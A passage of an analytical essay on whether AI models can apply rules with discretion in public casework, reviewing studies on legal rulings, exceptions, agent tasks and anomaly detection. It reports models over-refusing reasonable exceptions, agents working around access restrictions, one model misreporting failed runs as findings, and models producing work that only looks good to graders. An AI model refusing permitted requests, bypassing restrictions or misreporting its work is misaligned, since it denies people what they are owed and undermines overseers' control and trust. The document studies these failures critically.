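The other rules banned vehicles from a park, shoes indoors and the shooting of wild animals. In the first experiment, 115 people and four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2) rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, that each character had broken the rule. The original stories were already online, so the models' training data might have included people's answers to them. Nunes and colleagues therefore wrote a matching set after all four models had finished training. In one of the new stories, for example, a squawking parrot replaced the monkey. Each model completed the experiment 240 times, 120 with each set.

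Both text and purpose affected every model's ratings. With the old stories, breaking the text raised a model's rating by 3.1 to 4.2 points, and defeating the purpose raised it by 1.7 to 2.6. With the new stories, the weights were closer together, at 2.6 to 3.5 points for text and 2.4 to 3.2 for purpose. People also gave slightly less weight to the text of the new stories (2.8 points, down from 3.1). Nunes and colleagues had designed the two sets to match, and they neither expected this difference nor can explain it. But if the models were only repeating remembered answers, there would be no reason to expect their ratings to shift in the same direction as people's.

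In the second experiment, Nunes and colleagues gave the stories to four smaller and cheaper models: Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3. They varied the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the question, and in half of the runs they reversed the scale so that 1 meant strong agreement. The rule's text affected the ratings roughly twice as much as its purpose did, and both effects held under every change. The researchers then averaged the ratings for each type of case and compared them with people's. The median correlation was about 0.91, and the lowest was 0.775, from GPT-5 Mini.

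These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because text and purpose agree in half of the cases. Suppose that breaking the text raises people's average rating by 3 points and defeating the purpose raises it by 1.5. A machine that looked only at the text, and ignored the purpose completely, would still correlate with people at

3 / √(3² + 1.5²) ≈ 0.89

The separate effect of purpose on each model's ratings is therefore much better evidence. The results on meaning itself are less encouraging. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared models with people on how an ordinary speaker would understand a legal text, and the correlations were moderate at best.

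A model can also give weight to a rule's purpose and still follow the text when the two conflict. In the third experiment, models answered yes or no to whether a character had broken the rule. For characters who had broken only its text, like Derek with his guide dog, Claude 3 answered yes in 89% of cases when the prompt mentioned a four-second limit and in 98% when it mentioned a fifteen-second wait. Gemini Pro answered yes in 54% and 70%. If Claude 3 had refused everyone it found to have broken a rule, it would have refused the woman in the housing case nearly every time.

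People rely more on a rule's purpose when they have to answer within four seconds, and more on its text after a forced wait of fifteen. A model that answers with a single number gets no extra thinking time from a sentence about waiting, so a competent model should ignore the time limits in its prompt. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 ignored them, but Claude 3, Gemini Pro and the four smaller models did not, although only two of the smaller models followed the human pattern. The models may therefore be partly imitating published results, in addition to using whatever understanding they have.

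The last experiment varied how much reasoning five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, could do before answering. More reasoning made little difference to most of them. Claude Sonnet 5 relied somewhat less on the rule's text at higher settings, with the text's weight falling from 0.79 to 0.69 on a yes-or-no scale. Nunes and colleagues conclude that the models apply rules fluently, as people do, without working out each answer. They also read a few reasoning texts from GPT-OSS, an open model. Most argued from the rule's text, even when a character had defeated only the rule's purpose. The sample is small, but it fits the worry that a model's written reasons may not be what produced its answer.

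Each model's ratings of the same case also varied less than different people's ratings did. In the first experiment, the standard deviation of ratings for the same case averaged 1.16 for people and between 0.57 and 0.70 for the models, though the difference was statistically clear only for Claude 3 and GPT-4o. Nunes and colleagues had already tuned each model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, to match the human spread as closely as possible. An office that used one model would lose some of the disagreement between colleagues that can expose a bad reading of a rule.

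### Models that follow the law more closely than judges

Models look much more rigid in two experiments on legal cases. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. The appeal is by a senior military officer whom a tribunal convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. He argues that he is not guilty because he did not specifically direct his help towards the crimes.

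Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant's character. Some participants received a precedent that did not require specific direction, which favoured upholding the conviction, and the others received one that did. The defendant either was remorseful and had joined a reconciliation commission after the war, or had publicly ridiculed the tribunal. By design, his character had no bearing on the legal question.

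GPT-4o decided the appeal 100 times, 25 for each combination. It followed the precedent more often than not, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. The judges were swayed by the defendant's character, and the precedent made no significant difference to them. When the precedent favoured conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while only 40% of the judges did. The students behaved much like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran call the students and the model formalists and the judges realists, after legal realism, the view that judges often depart from the stated law for moral, political or practical reasons.

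The design has two weaknesses. Judges could consider the precedent but did not have to follow it, and a judge might treat remorse as evidence of what the defendant had intended. In their written reasons, 63% of the students and 16% of the judges discussed how the ruling would affect future behaviour. GPT-4o never did; its opinions cited the precedent and the statute, which is competent legal work, but did not address the practical effects of the choice of rule.

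Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge by telling it that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. GPT-4o then mentioned the defendant's work for reconciliation but wrote that it did not make up for his crimes, and precedent no longer affected its decisions. When they asked it to predict how 25 federal judges would vote, it predicted 17 or 18 votes for the conviction in every version of the case.

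Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, chose a more ordinary dispute for their next test because few judges see a war-crimes appeal. Klerman and Spamann had given the same dispute to 61 federal judges. A woman suffers severe injuries in a car that her friend is driving, and sues him. A court values her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska has no cap. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

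Which state's law applies depends on the court. Courts in Wyoming follow a rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. Courts in South Dakota follow a standard and apply the law of the state most closely connected with the dispute and the parties. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both parties lived. They wrote eight versions of the case, varying the court, the place of the accident and which party was more likeable. The accident and the shared home were always in different states, so the correct answer changed with the court.

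GPT-5 decided each version 25 times and followed the law, as Klerman and Spamann had defined it, in all 200 decisions. The judges followed it in 52% of theirs. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges showed a statistically significant preference for the more likeable party. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92% and GPT-4o 90%. GPT-4.1 scored only 50%, because it always applied the law of the state where both people lived, which was right in South Dakota and wrong in Wyoming.

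### Whether the judges erred or did justice

The judges' departures from the law leaned against the Kansas cap, even though their score of 52% looks like guessing. They applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%. The gap was 8 percentage points under Wyoming's rule and 17 under South Dakota's standard. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unjust to take away two-thirds of a badly injured woman's compensation, and that the vaguer law gave them "cover" for avoiding it. Many judges have disliked such caps in real cases, and fourteen state supreme courts have struck them down, including Kansas's in 2019, after Klerman and Spamann ran their experiment. Other judges in the experiment may have confused who lived where, since they had only 50 minutes.

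Posner and Saran also doubt that the South Dakota standard has a single right answer. Under that standard, judges consider several connections, including the place of the injury, and the legal materials given to the judges allow courts to depart from the law of the shared home. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all taken place there. In Dworkin's terms, the judge was exercising weak discretion. If the choice was a reasonable use of the standard, Klerman and Spamann marked a permissible decision as an error.

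This excuse is much weaker under Wyoming's rule. The judges followed the law about 77% of the time on average in the four versions set in Wyoming, compared with about 45% in the four set in South Dakota. (The versions had different numbers of judges, so these averages do not combine to 52%.) GPT-5 still did better in the Wyoming versions, where the right answer is hardest to dispute, but the gap is roughly half as large.

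The judges were less formalist, but that does not make them purposive. Posner and Saran mention a common defence of caps, that juries tend to overcompensate people for injuries that are hard to value. In this case a judge had set the amount, so someone applying the cap by its purpose might have asked whether that reason applied. Believing that every victim deserves full compensation is instead an objection to having a cap. Similarly, a caseworker with a power to make exceptions may waive the residence condition for someone who did not move in order to claim, but not because she thinks the council should also pay people who did.

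### Why the results do not conflict

Nunes and colleagues found that models respond to a rule's purpose, while Posner and Saran found that the better models apply the law and disregard everything else. These findings are compatible because sympathy for a party is different from the purpose of a rule. Nunes and colleagues stated the purpose in every story. The extra facts that Posner and Saran's models ignored were mostly about who deserved pity, and a good caseworker would often ignore those too. A recent widower who moved house to claim the grant may be as pitiable as the woman who fled, but the condition exists to deter applicants like him.

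But a fact that arouses sympathy can also be relevant to the decision. The violence in the woman's old home makes us feel sorry for her, and it is also the evidence that she did not move for the money. A model that has learned to disregard sad personal circumstances might disregard the violence too. In the war-crimes case, GPT-4o acknowledged the defendant's later conduct and then dismissed it, which shows what such a mistake could look like.

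Nunes and colleagues asked whether someone had broken a rule, whereas Posner and Saran asked for a ruling under the law. Neither experiment told the model that it could depart from a rule and then scored whether it was right to do so.

### When models could make an exception

DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, seem to have come closest to testing whether models apply a rule by its purpose. They wrote ten policies, each with a request that broke the policy by varying margins, and asked 303 Americans and 13 models whether to grant it. One policy let a shop accept returned shirts only in their original condition, and a customer's shirt had arrived torn. Most people (72.7%) would have accepted the return, while the models usually refused. When a family's monthly income was $1 above the $150 limit for same-day food stamps, 79.1% of people would have provided them.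 People became more lenient as the violation got smaller, but the models mostly did not.

Asking for more reasoning helped little. In one case, a friend had said to pay no more than $10 for flour for a birthday cake, and the cheapest flour cost $10.01. GPT-4o, told to judge by the consequences, declined to buy it because the friend might be upset. Training GPT-4o on 50 people's decisions and explanations for a single policy worked better, reducing the average gap between its refusal rates and people's from 43 percentage points to 16. On policies outside that training, the gap was 24 points. DiSorbo and colleagues also found that the trained models' refusals followed the severity of each violation, much as people's did. The models had therefore not become lenient about everything, unlike ShieldGemma after Chance and Chang amended its policy on slurs. At least some of this rigidity therefore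 comes from how companies train their models, and more training can reduce it.

Still, a refusal in this experiment is not always a mistake. The prompts included no reasons for the policies, and only one, about a professor's deadline for a final paper, mentioned exceptions, which it ruled out. The shirt case is still a fair test, because most people can guess that the shop wants to avoid paying for damage that customers cause. The food stamps case is much less clear. Any income limit leaves some families just above it, and a welfare counsellor who paid all of them would have raised the limit on her own. DiSorbo and colleagues compared the models with members of the public, and they note that professionals might follow policies more closely. The models, which included GPT-4o, o1 and Claude Opus 4, are also much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

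More recent models have shown a related rigidity when giving advice. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tests models on 1,290 cases in which someone asks for help getting round a rule. Outside a control group, either the rule was unjust, absurd, unfairly applied or imposed without legitimate authority, or the person had a good reason for an exception. Across 18 model configurations, including versions of Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the models refused 75.4% of the requests outside the control group, yet they engaged with the reason against the rule in 57.5% of cases.

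Some of these refusals are defensible, because the users wanted to evade the rule, not appeal against it, and a model that advises a stranger has no authority to grant exceptions. The housing office could give a model that authority. But a model can recognise a reason without acting on it. It could explain well why the residence condition should not apply to the woman and still refuse her, so anyone who tests a model by reading its explanations could misjudge how it will decide.

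### A direct test on the housing grant

A better test would give the model the scheme's text, the council's reason for the residence condition, and a clause saying whether caseworkers may waive the condition when applying it would not serve that reason. The examiner would then change one of these at a time, along with the applicant's story. Six cases are enough to show how it would work:

| Applicant | Purpose of the condition | Waiver allowed? | Correct decision |
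|---|---|---|---|
| Fled violence four months ago | Deter strategic moves | Yes | Pay |
| Fled violence four months ago | Deter strategic moves | No | Refuse |
| Fled violence four months ago | Reserve grants for long-standing residents | Yes | Refuse |
| Recently widowed, moved four months ago in order to claim | Deter strategic moves | Yes | Refuse |
| Rude to staff, moved four months ago because the landlord sold the house | Deter strategic moves | Yes | Pay |
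| Moved thirteen months ago in order to claim | Deter strategic moves | Yes | Pay |

Although the last applicant has defeated the purpose of the condition, he gets the grant because the clause lets caseworkers waive the condition but not add a new one. The woman's second case is the hardest to accept. If a model refuses her in that case, the refusal should include a notice that the model has no power to decide otherwise, so that she can take the matter to somebody who does.

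A single percentage would be a poor way to score this. A program that only compared four with twelve would get four of the six cases right, but would fail both people for whom the council had written the waiver. A model that looked only at motives would get three right, because it would ignore the limits on its authority, the change of purpose and the text that protects the last applicant. The examiner should therefore count wrongful refusals separately from wrongful exceptions. A council could then decide which kind of error it minds more, but it could not choose a system that never makes exceptions where the law forbids officials to apply a policy blindly. The examiner should also run each case many times, since models sometimes answer the same question differently.

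Aristotle advised asking what the lawmaker would have said. The councillors who adopted the condition could set the correct answers by deciding each case before seeing any model's answers, and the examiner could drop the cases on which they disagree. Experienced caseworkers should take the same test, because we have not measured how often a housing officer would get these six cases right, and the judges in Klerman and Spamann's experiment did far worse than most people would have guessed.

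## Working out what a task is for

In the test on the housing grant, the examiner tells the model why the council adopted the residence condition, as Nunes and colleagues stated the purpose of every rule in their stories. A council can often supply such a reason, because somebody had to argue for the rule before the council adopted it, and minutes or guidance may record the argument. Everyday tasks seldom come with a stated purpose. Suppose a manager asks a caseworker to look over the housing backlog and see how things stand. He may want a number to give a committee, or he may fear that urgent claims are stuck behind routine ones. A caseworker who has worked for him for years will probably know why he is asking, and a new one can ask him.

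The purpose of a task is the result somebody wants from the work. It affects which files to open first, when to stop and what to leave alone, while the purpose of a rule affects how an official should treat a case. An agent could apply every rule correctly and still misjudge the purpose of its task, for example by giving the manager an exact count of the backlog while the woman who fled waits at the bottom of it.

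### When a target replaces the goal

A proxy is something an organisation measures in place of a goal that is slow or hard to measure. The housing office wants to make correct decisions promptly, but nobody can count correct decisions at the end of each week. So the office tells caseworkers to close files within ten days. This is a reasonable proxy, since delay harms applicants and is easy to measure.

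Suppose 100 applications arrive. The caseworker can decide 80 within a week, but the other 20 depend on evidence that takes three weeks to arrive, such as a letter from a refuge. If she waits for it, she closes 80% of the files on time. If she refuses those 20 applicants on the tenth day for lack of evidence, she closes 100% on time. If ten of them then apply again with their letters, she can close those files quickly too, and she will have a record of 110 files, all closed on time. She has broken no rule, because an applicant without evidence has not shown that she qualifies for a waiver, but the woman who fled has been refused because her letter was slow to arrive.

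A measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it, a general problem economists call Goodhart's law. A caseworker who understands what the target is for can miss the target in these 20 cases and explain why, whereas a program that optimises the target has no other goal that would justify missing it.

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on algorithms that child welfare agencies have used to predict the risk of maltreatment. Earlier researchers had argued that predicting risk does not match the agencies' goal of improving children's welfare, because it draws attention to a family's problems and away from its strengths, with biased and punitive results. Some tools used how well a family cooperated with caseworkers to predict maltreatment, but did not assess whether the agency's help was working.

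Moon and colleagues worked with a large Canadian agency that suspected its caseworkers were staying involved with some families for too long, which is intrusive and takes time from other families. A deadline for closing cases would have been an easy proxy, but it would have encouraged workers to leave families who still needed them. The researchers looked instead at the agency's service plans, which record an objective, an activity meant to achieve it, and often a reason. In one plan, the objective is for a child to grow up with parents who handle conflict healthily. The activity is for a family member to learn to control his anger, because the children have seen physical aggression. Because the purpose is written down, a worker can see that an anger management course is not enough if the fights continue.

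Moon and colleagues used Llama 3.1, which they could run locally to protect the families' data, to track progress towards these goals in caseworkers' notes. It could flag some progress and some departures from the plan, but it failed to detect when a case was developing in a way that called for a trained social worker's judgement, which is where caseworkers would have wanted help. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so a current model might do much better.

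### Ten models and an open instruction

Kozachek and Srivastava tested what agents do when the instruction leaves the task open. They built four folders of synthetic records, for a city's participatory budget, a hospital's ward staffing plan, a college's course catalogue and a municipality's monitoring of its waterways. Each folder contained unresolved issues, such as a review awaiting a decision or a shortfall for one group that was visible only by comparing several files. Every issue fell within the team's authority, and the records determined the correct resolution. Nothing in a folder changed unless the agent changed it, so the agent could not wait for an email and react.

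Ten models each ran 15 times in every combination of four scenarios and four instructions, for a total of 2,400 runs. Three of the instructions were open-ended: "Do what you want", "Explore the environment and decide what to do" and "You have no assigned task". The fourth asked for a short text file summarising the files in the directory. An agent could take up to 50 turns, with one action per turn, such as opening or writing a file.

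Under the open-ended instructions, agents read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a file or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. They spent much of their effort rereading the same files. When they had to write a summary, they produced something in 86.0% of runs but read the records in only half. An office that judged them by completed summaries would have missed how often they skipped the records.

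The 18.7% figure is a poor measure of judgement, though. An agent that is told it has no task and writes nothing has arguably obeyed, and leaving public records alone without a clear instruction is often wise. In just 0.8% of runs, however, the agent stated that the files should stay as they were. In 32.4%, it stated that it needed an instruction, but the software gave it no way to ask for one. Kozachek and Srivastava recorded these runs as inaction when the agent wrote nothing, although a manager might have welcomed the question. In about half of all open-ended runs, the agent wrote no file and gave neither explanation.

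They therefore added a "directed" condition, closer to what a busy manager might say: "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Each model ran 60 times. The table shows how often each model named an unresolved issue, worked on one, left a file whose checkable claims were all correct, and left a file that contradicted the records.

| Model | Named an issue | Worked on one | Accurate file | Contradicting file |
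|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 87% | 47% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% | 20% | 22% | 0% |
| Apertus 8B | 23% | 7% | 25% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 2% | 3% | 0% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Small | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 87% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

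Several models could evidently identify what needed doing. GLM-4.5-Air named an issue in all 60 runs but worked on none. It did not write a list of the issues either, so the manager would have come back to an untouched folder. This is hard to defend even if the instruction to "see what needs doing" is read literally, as not asking the model to do the work.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently. In 97% of runs it stated that it needed an instruction, yet in 87% it worked on an issue. It wrote a file that contradicted the records in 21 of its 60 runs and an accurate one in another 28, so 43% of the 49 runs with checkable content contained an error. The errors Kozachek and Srivastava describe are wrong budget figures and record counts, which suggests that the model identified the job fairly well but was careless with the facts. The comparison with the other models is imperfect because Claude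 Sonnet 4.5 ran through different software and may have made many more claims that could be wrong.

The two researchers' university used the test to choose an assistant for admissions advice. The university counted contradictions, attempts to probe the system's limits and invalid actions as failures, and files with no real content as a drawback. It chose Mistral Small, which had no contradictions or invalid actions and almost no probing, but had produced anything in only 3.3% of the open-ended runs. The absence of false statements is itself a proxy, and a model that hardly writes anything will score well on it. The choice is easier to defend if students will ask the assistant specific questions, because what the model does unprompted then matters less. But a test in which it wrote so little is little evidence that its answers will be right.

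Most of the ten models were small or old. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest in the directed condition, was more than a year old by December 2026, and the panel included none of the leading models of that time. The 18.7% figure therefore should not be used to predict what current agents would do. The results are still useful because they show that an agent can notice a problem without acting on it, or act on it with the wrong figures, and an office can test for both.

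### Newer models and an employer's standard

Recent agents can carry out much more office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well an agent uses a computer. Some agents can also do a lot with a loose request. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to make the most impressive thing he could share with his readers. In one attempt, it produced a video that he thought showed creativity and judgement. But Mollick had told the model that the video should grab people quickly and show the range of what the model could do, so he had given it the purpose and left the means open. The manager who asks about the backlog leaves the purpose open too, so the agent has to find it elsewhere.

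AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, comes closer to this problem, with projects spread across thousands of messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reported that the leading model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. This standard is severe, since one missed criterion fails a whole project, but on 31 of the 91 tasks no model met even half the criteria.

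The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, grading them by what it would expect of an employee. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round as a test of six models on 11 tasks. The two highest-scoring models met an average of 65% of the criteria. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this does not mean the models could do 65% of the job. Epoch would have rejected the same work from a person, or sent it back for revision, every time.

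GPT-6 Astra seems to have misunderstood the purpose of a pilot experiment it had to run on other AI models. It set their token budget, the limit on how much text they could produce, too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A researcher who kept in mind that the experiment was supposed to reveal something about the models would have suspected the settings. Claude Fable 5.1 made a similar mistake with a graphic. It had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart too crowded to communicate much, while a staff designer drew a simple one.

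Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that involve judgement. They dropped one basic chart task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates it. So models can meet an employer's standard, at least on a narrow task.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt and struggled to identify the important findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark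 results. An agency that chose between them by benchmark scores would have missed this difference.

A research group is very different from a benefits office, its staff may prefer work that resembles their own, and not all human employees meet the employer's standard either. But these models are among the strongest available, and much of what they got wrong was deciding what mattered, which a caseworker reviewing a backlog also has to do.

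### Agents that push a task too far

An agent can also pursue a task at the expense of other concerns. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Usually the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

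Suppose the housing agent needs to confirm a date, and the system denies it access to a police record. If the agent is concerned only with finishing the file, it will see the denial as an obstacle and searching elsewhere for the same information as good work. A caseworker would normally understand that the office has restricted the record to protect people, and that her task doesn't include bypassing the restriction. Working out what a task is for therefore includes working out how much the person who set it would want the agent to do to finish it.

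Kozachek and Srivastava found little of this behaviour. Only 0.7% of turns probed the limits of the system, and in most of those the agent was reasoning about software it could not load. This is reassuring about the models tested in those folders, but most of those models hardly acted at all. An agent that is better at finishing tasks has more chances to run into restrictions and more ways to get past them.

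### Whether progress will carry over to discretion

A model that fails Epoch's standard today could meet it soon. The evaluation group METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, counting length by how long a skilled person would take. In November 2026 METR reported that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which are largely about software. If that continued for a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of

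2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

Public models had already reached up to 27 hours on difficult tasks with checkable answers. METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

Some of this progress is likely to reach public offices, because much of casework has checkable answers, such as whether the refuge's letter matches the dates on the form. Developers can detect and train against errors like Claude Sonnet 4.5's wrong budget figures. Old reports, minutes and a manager's earlier requests also contain evidence of a task's purpose, and an agent that can work for longer can read more of them. Judgement may also improve without a complete answer key. When DiSorbo and colleagues trained GPT-4o on one policy, the improvement partly carried over to others.

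But training needs some way to score an answer. Where no answer key exists, developers must rely on someone's opinion of the work, which is another proxy, and a model may learn to produce work that merely looks good to the grader. Using a second AI system as the grader does not solve this. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a fake 3D render by GPT-5.5 that a grader could catch only by opening the project and inspecting the geometry, which a grader that cannot reliably operate the software will not do. In Hong's November tests, models also preferred their own output to better human work.

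An agent that learned from public offices' records would also have more chances to learn that it had been too generous than that it had been too strict. An auditor may find the mistake if the housing office pays someone who should not qualify. But if the office refuses the woman who fled, she may give up, and her file will look the same as a correctly closed case.

The gains will probably carry over well to finding and checking facts, and to working out a purpose that somebody has already settled. They are less likely to help where nobody has settled it. The manager may want the backlog cleared by the end of the month, while the committee wants fewer wrongful refusals. If the two have never discussed which should come first, an agent can't find the answer by reading. The best it could do is notice the conflict and ask, as a good caseworker would.

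### The missing tests

Few tests are designed for officials who want to know whether a model can do this. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues analysed 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks. They looked for realistic public-sector tasks that depend on one another, like the steps of a real process, and for measures of cost and fairness as well as performance. No benchmark met all their criteria, and the largest gaps were in public-sector relevance and the range of measures.

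The requirement for connected tasks matters because officials spend only a small part of their time on discretionary decisions, and much of the rest preparing and coordinating them. Rystrøm and colleagues note that reviewers of past failures, including the Dutch benefits scandal, often blame too much attention to the decision itself and too little to the steps before and after it. A test in which a model decides a housing case from a tidy file doesn't measure whether the model can tell if the file is complete.

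Commercial benchmarks may not fill the gap. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a new set of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law. They left out government to concentrate on the fields where they expect frontier models to have the most impact.

An office can build its own test scenario, starting from a redacted copy of a team's working folder. Kozachek and Srivastava estimate that running one model through one scenario 60 times costs roughly $3. Someone must first mark the issues in the folder and record the correct resolution of each, so the test covers only questions the office has already answered. A housing office could add a few issues on which its managers disagree, give the agent a way to ask questions, and score it on whether it identifies the disagreement before it changes any file.

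## Recognising an unusual case

A manager who asks an agent to see what needs doing has told it to look for problems. Housing applications don't come with that instruction, and a caseworker or program that doesn't notice an unusual application won't consider the purpose of the residence condition.

### Four applicants who need different responses

It is tempting to lump difficult cases together and send them all to a person. But the right response depends on why a case is difficult:

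| Applicant | What the file shows | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| A man who has lived on a narrowboat for six years and moors somewhere new every fortnight | 26 addresses in the past year | Ask what the condition is for, or pass the case to somebody who can |
| A tenant who got his keys on 1 March, moved in on 20 March and applied the following 10 March | Twelve months by one date, less by the other | Follow the office's past practice and decide |
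| A woman who writes that she "had to leave" her last home | A short stay, and a remark that hints at a reason to waive the condition | Ask her why she left |
| The woman who fled violence four months ago, on a form with no space for her reason | An ordinary short stay | None that the file could prompt |

The man on the boat has a case unlike any the office has seen. The condition is measured in months at an address, and he has had either 26 addresses in a year or none. The tenant's case is familiar, because caseworkers have argued about keys and moving dates before, but reasonable people could decide it either way. The woman who "had to leave" has left out a fact, and anyone who notices the omission knows what to ask.

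The woman who fled is the hardest to help. Her case is as unusual as the boat-dweller's, but if she sent no letter, her file looks the same as that of a man who moved four months ago to claim.

A more intelligent system would do no better with such a file. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a similar problem in ShARC, a test in which a system reads a policy and answers questions about it. In two of the test's records, someone who lives in Minnesota and plans to study nursing asks whether they qualify for a benefit open only to American Indians. The system sees the same information in both records. According to the answer key, it should ask whether the person is American Indian in one, but answer "No" in the other, because a hidden field already contains the person's reply. A system that responds the same way to both records will therefore get at least one wrong.

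In ShARC, the policy indicates which question to ask, but the housing office would have to add a question to its form about the reason for moving. If the woman left the answer blank, the gap in her case would be visible and much easier to catch, although some people who have fled will not want to write down why.

### Why a classifier can be confidently wrong

A trained classifier computes a raw score for each category and usually converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

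pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

Here zᵢ is the raw score for category i, k is the number of categories, and exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. The denominator is the sum of all the possible numerators, so the probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose the council's classifier has three categories:

| | Pay | Refuse | Refer to fraud team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, ordinary recent arrival | 1 | 4 | 0 |
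| Raw scores, man on the boat | −7 | −4 | −8 |
| Probabilities for both | 4.7% | 93.6% | 1.7% |

The boat-dweller's low scores may mean that he resembles none of the past applicants. But softmax depends only on the differences between scores, which are the same for both men, so it gives them the same probabilities. The classifier has no "none of these" category, so it divides 100% among its three outcomes. The council could add a fourth category for cases that fit nowhere else, but it would need examples for training, and it has hardly any for rare combinations of traits.

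Strange inputs can even raise a classifier's confidence. Take a simpler one that chooses only between paying and refusing, and suppose that each address in the past year widens the gap between the two scores by 0.3 in favour of refusal. For an applicant with two addresses, the probability of refusal is

1 / (1 + exp(−0.6)) ≈ 65%

For the man on the boat, with 26, it is

1 / (1 + exp(−7.8)) ≈ 99.96%

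If no earlier applicant had more than five addresses, the classifier has extended a pattern far beyond the cases it was trained on, and its confidence has increased with distance from those cases.

### Detecting what the training data left out

Engineers can add a separate check on whether a case resembles the training data at all, which they call out-of-distribution detection. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extension of their 2022 conference paper, treat incoming cases as a mixture:

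D = (1 − π) × D_in + π × D_out

D_in is the distribution that produced the training data. D_out produces cases from categories the training data lacked, and π is the share of such cases. A successful detector puts cases from D_in in the right categories and flags those from D_out. This is difficult because the training data give no information about D_out or π.

Fang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can learn to recognise unusual cases in general if they may overlap with ordinary ones. To see roughly why, imagine two councils with identical old files. Next year, one will receive applications from people on boats, and the other from people who fled violence and whose forms look like those for ordinary short stays. An algorithm trained on the old files will produce the same detector for both councils, but no single detector works best for both.

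Detection can be impossible to learn even when the two groups never overlap. Fang and colleagues show that, in this setting, fully connected neural networks, a standard design, can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A form with 20 yes-or-no boxes meets this condition, but it can be filled in about a million (2²⁰) ways, and the theorem does not guarantee that one council's files are enough to learn from. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect a detector that works everywhere.

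Detection is more feasible in practice than this suggests. Fang and colleagues also find that it is learnable for images whose content and style differ clearly from the training set, and 26 addresses in a year would stand out in much the same way. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) note that existing methods work reasonably well, and show that several negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning called non-uniform learnability.

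Even a good detector may flag the wrong cases, though, because a statistically unusual case doesn't necessarily call for different treatment. It might flag everyone on a newly built estate because their postcode is new, but not the woman who fled.

### Answering only above a threshold

A council could also let the system decide only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and send the rest of the cases to a person. Researchers call this selective prediction. A higher threshold normally reduces errors among the cases the system decides, but it also reduces coverage, the share of cases it decides.

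*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) provides data from a very different field. A language model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis and then tried to resolve them. Its estimates averaged 62%, and it succeeded with 10%. Grouping the results by the model's estimate shows what a threshold would have done:

| Minimum stated chance | Problems attempted | Solved |
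|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87 | 9 (10%) |
| 70% | 26 | 6 (23%) |
| 80% | 9 | 3 (33%) |

The estimates were far too high but still helped to rank the problems. Anyone who relied on the ranking would have tripled the success rate but missed six of the nine solutions.

A confidence threshold mainly finds borderline cases, which is a problem for the housing office. If the program refers only cases where its confidence is below 95%, it sends the applicant with two addresses to a caseworker but refuses the man on the boat without consulting her. The caseworker then spends her day on familiar disputes that could reasonably go either way and never sees the cases that need fresh thought.

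### Where 100,000 applications go

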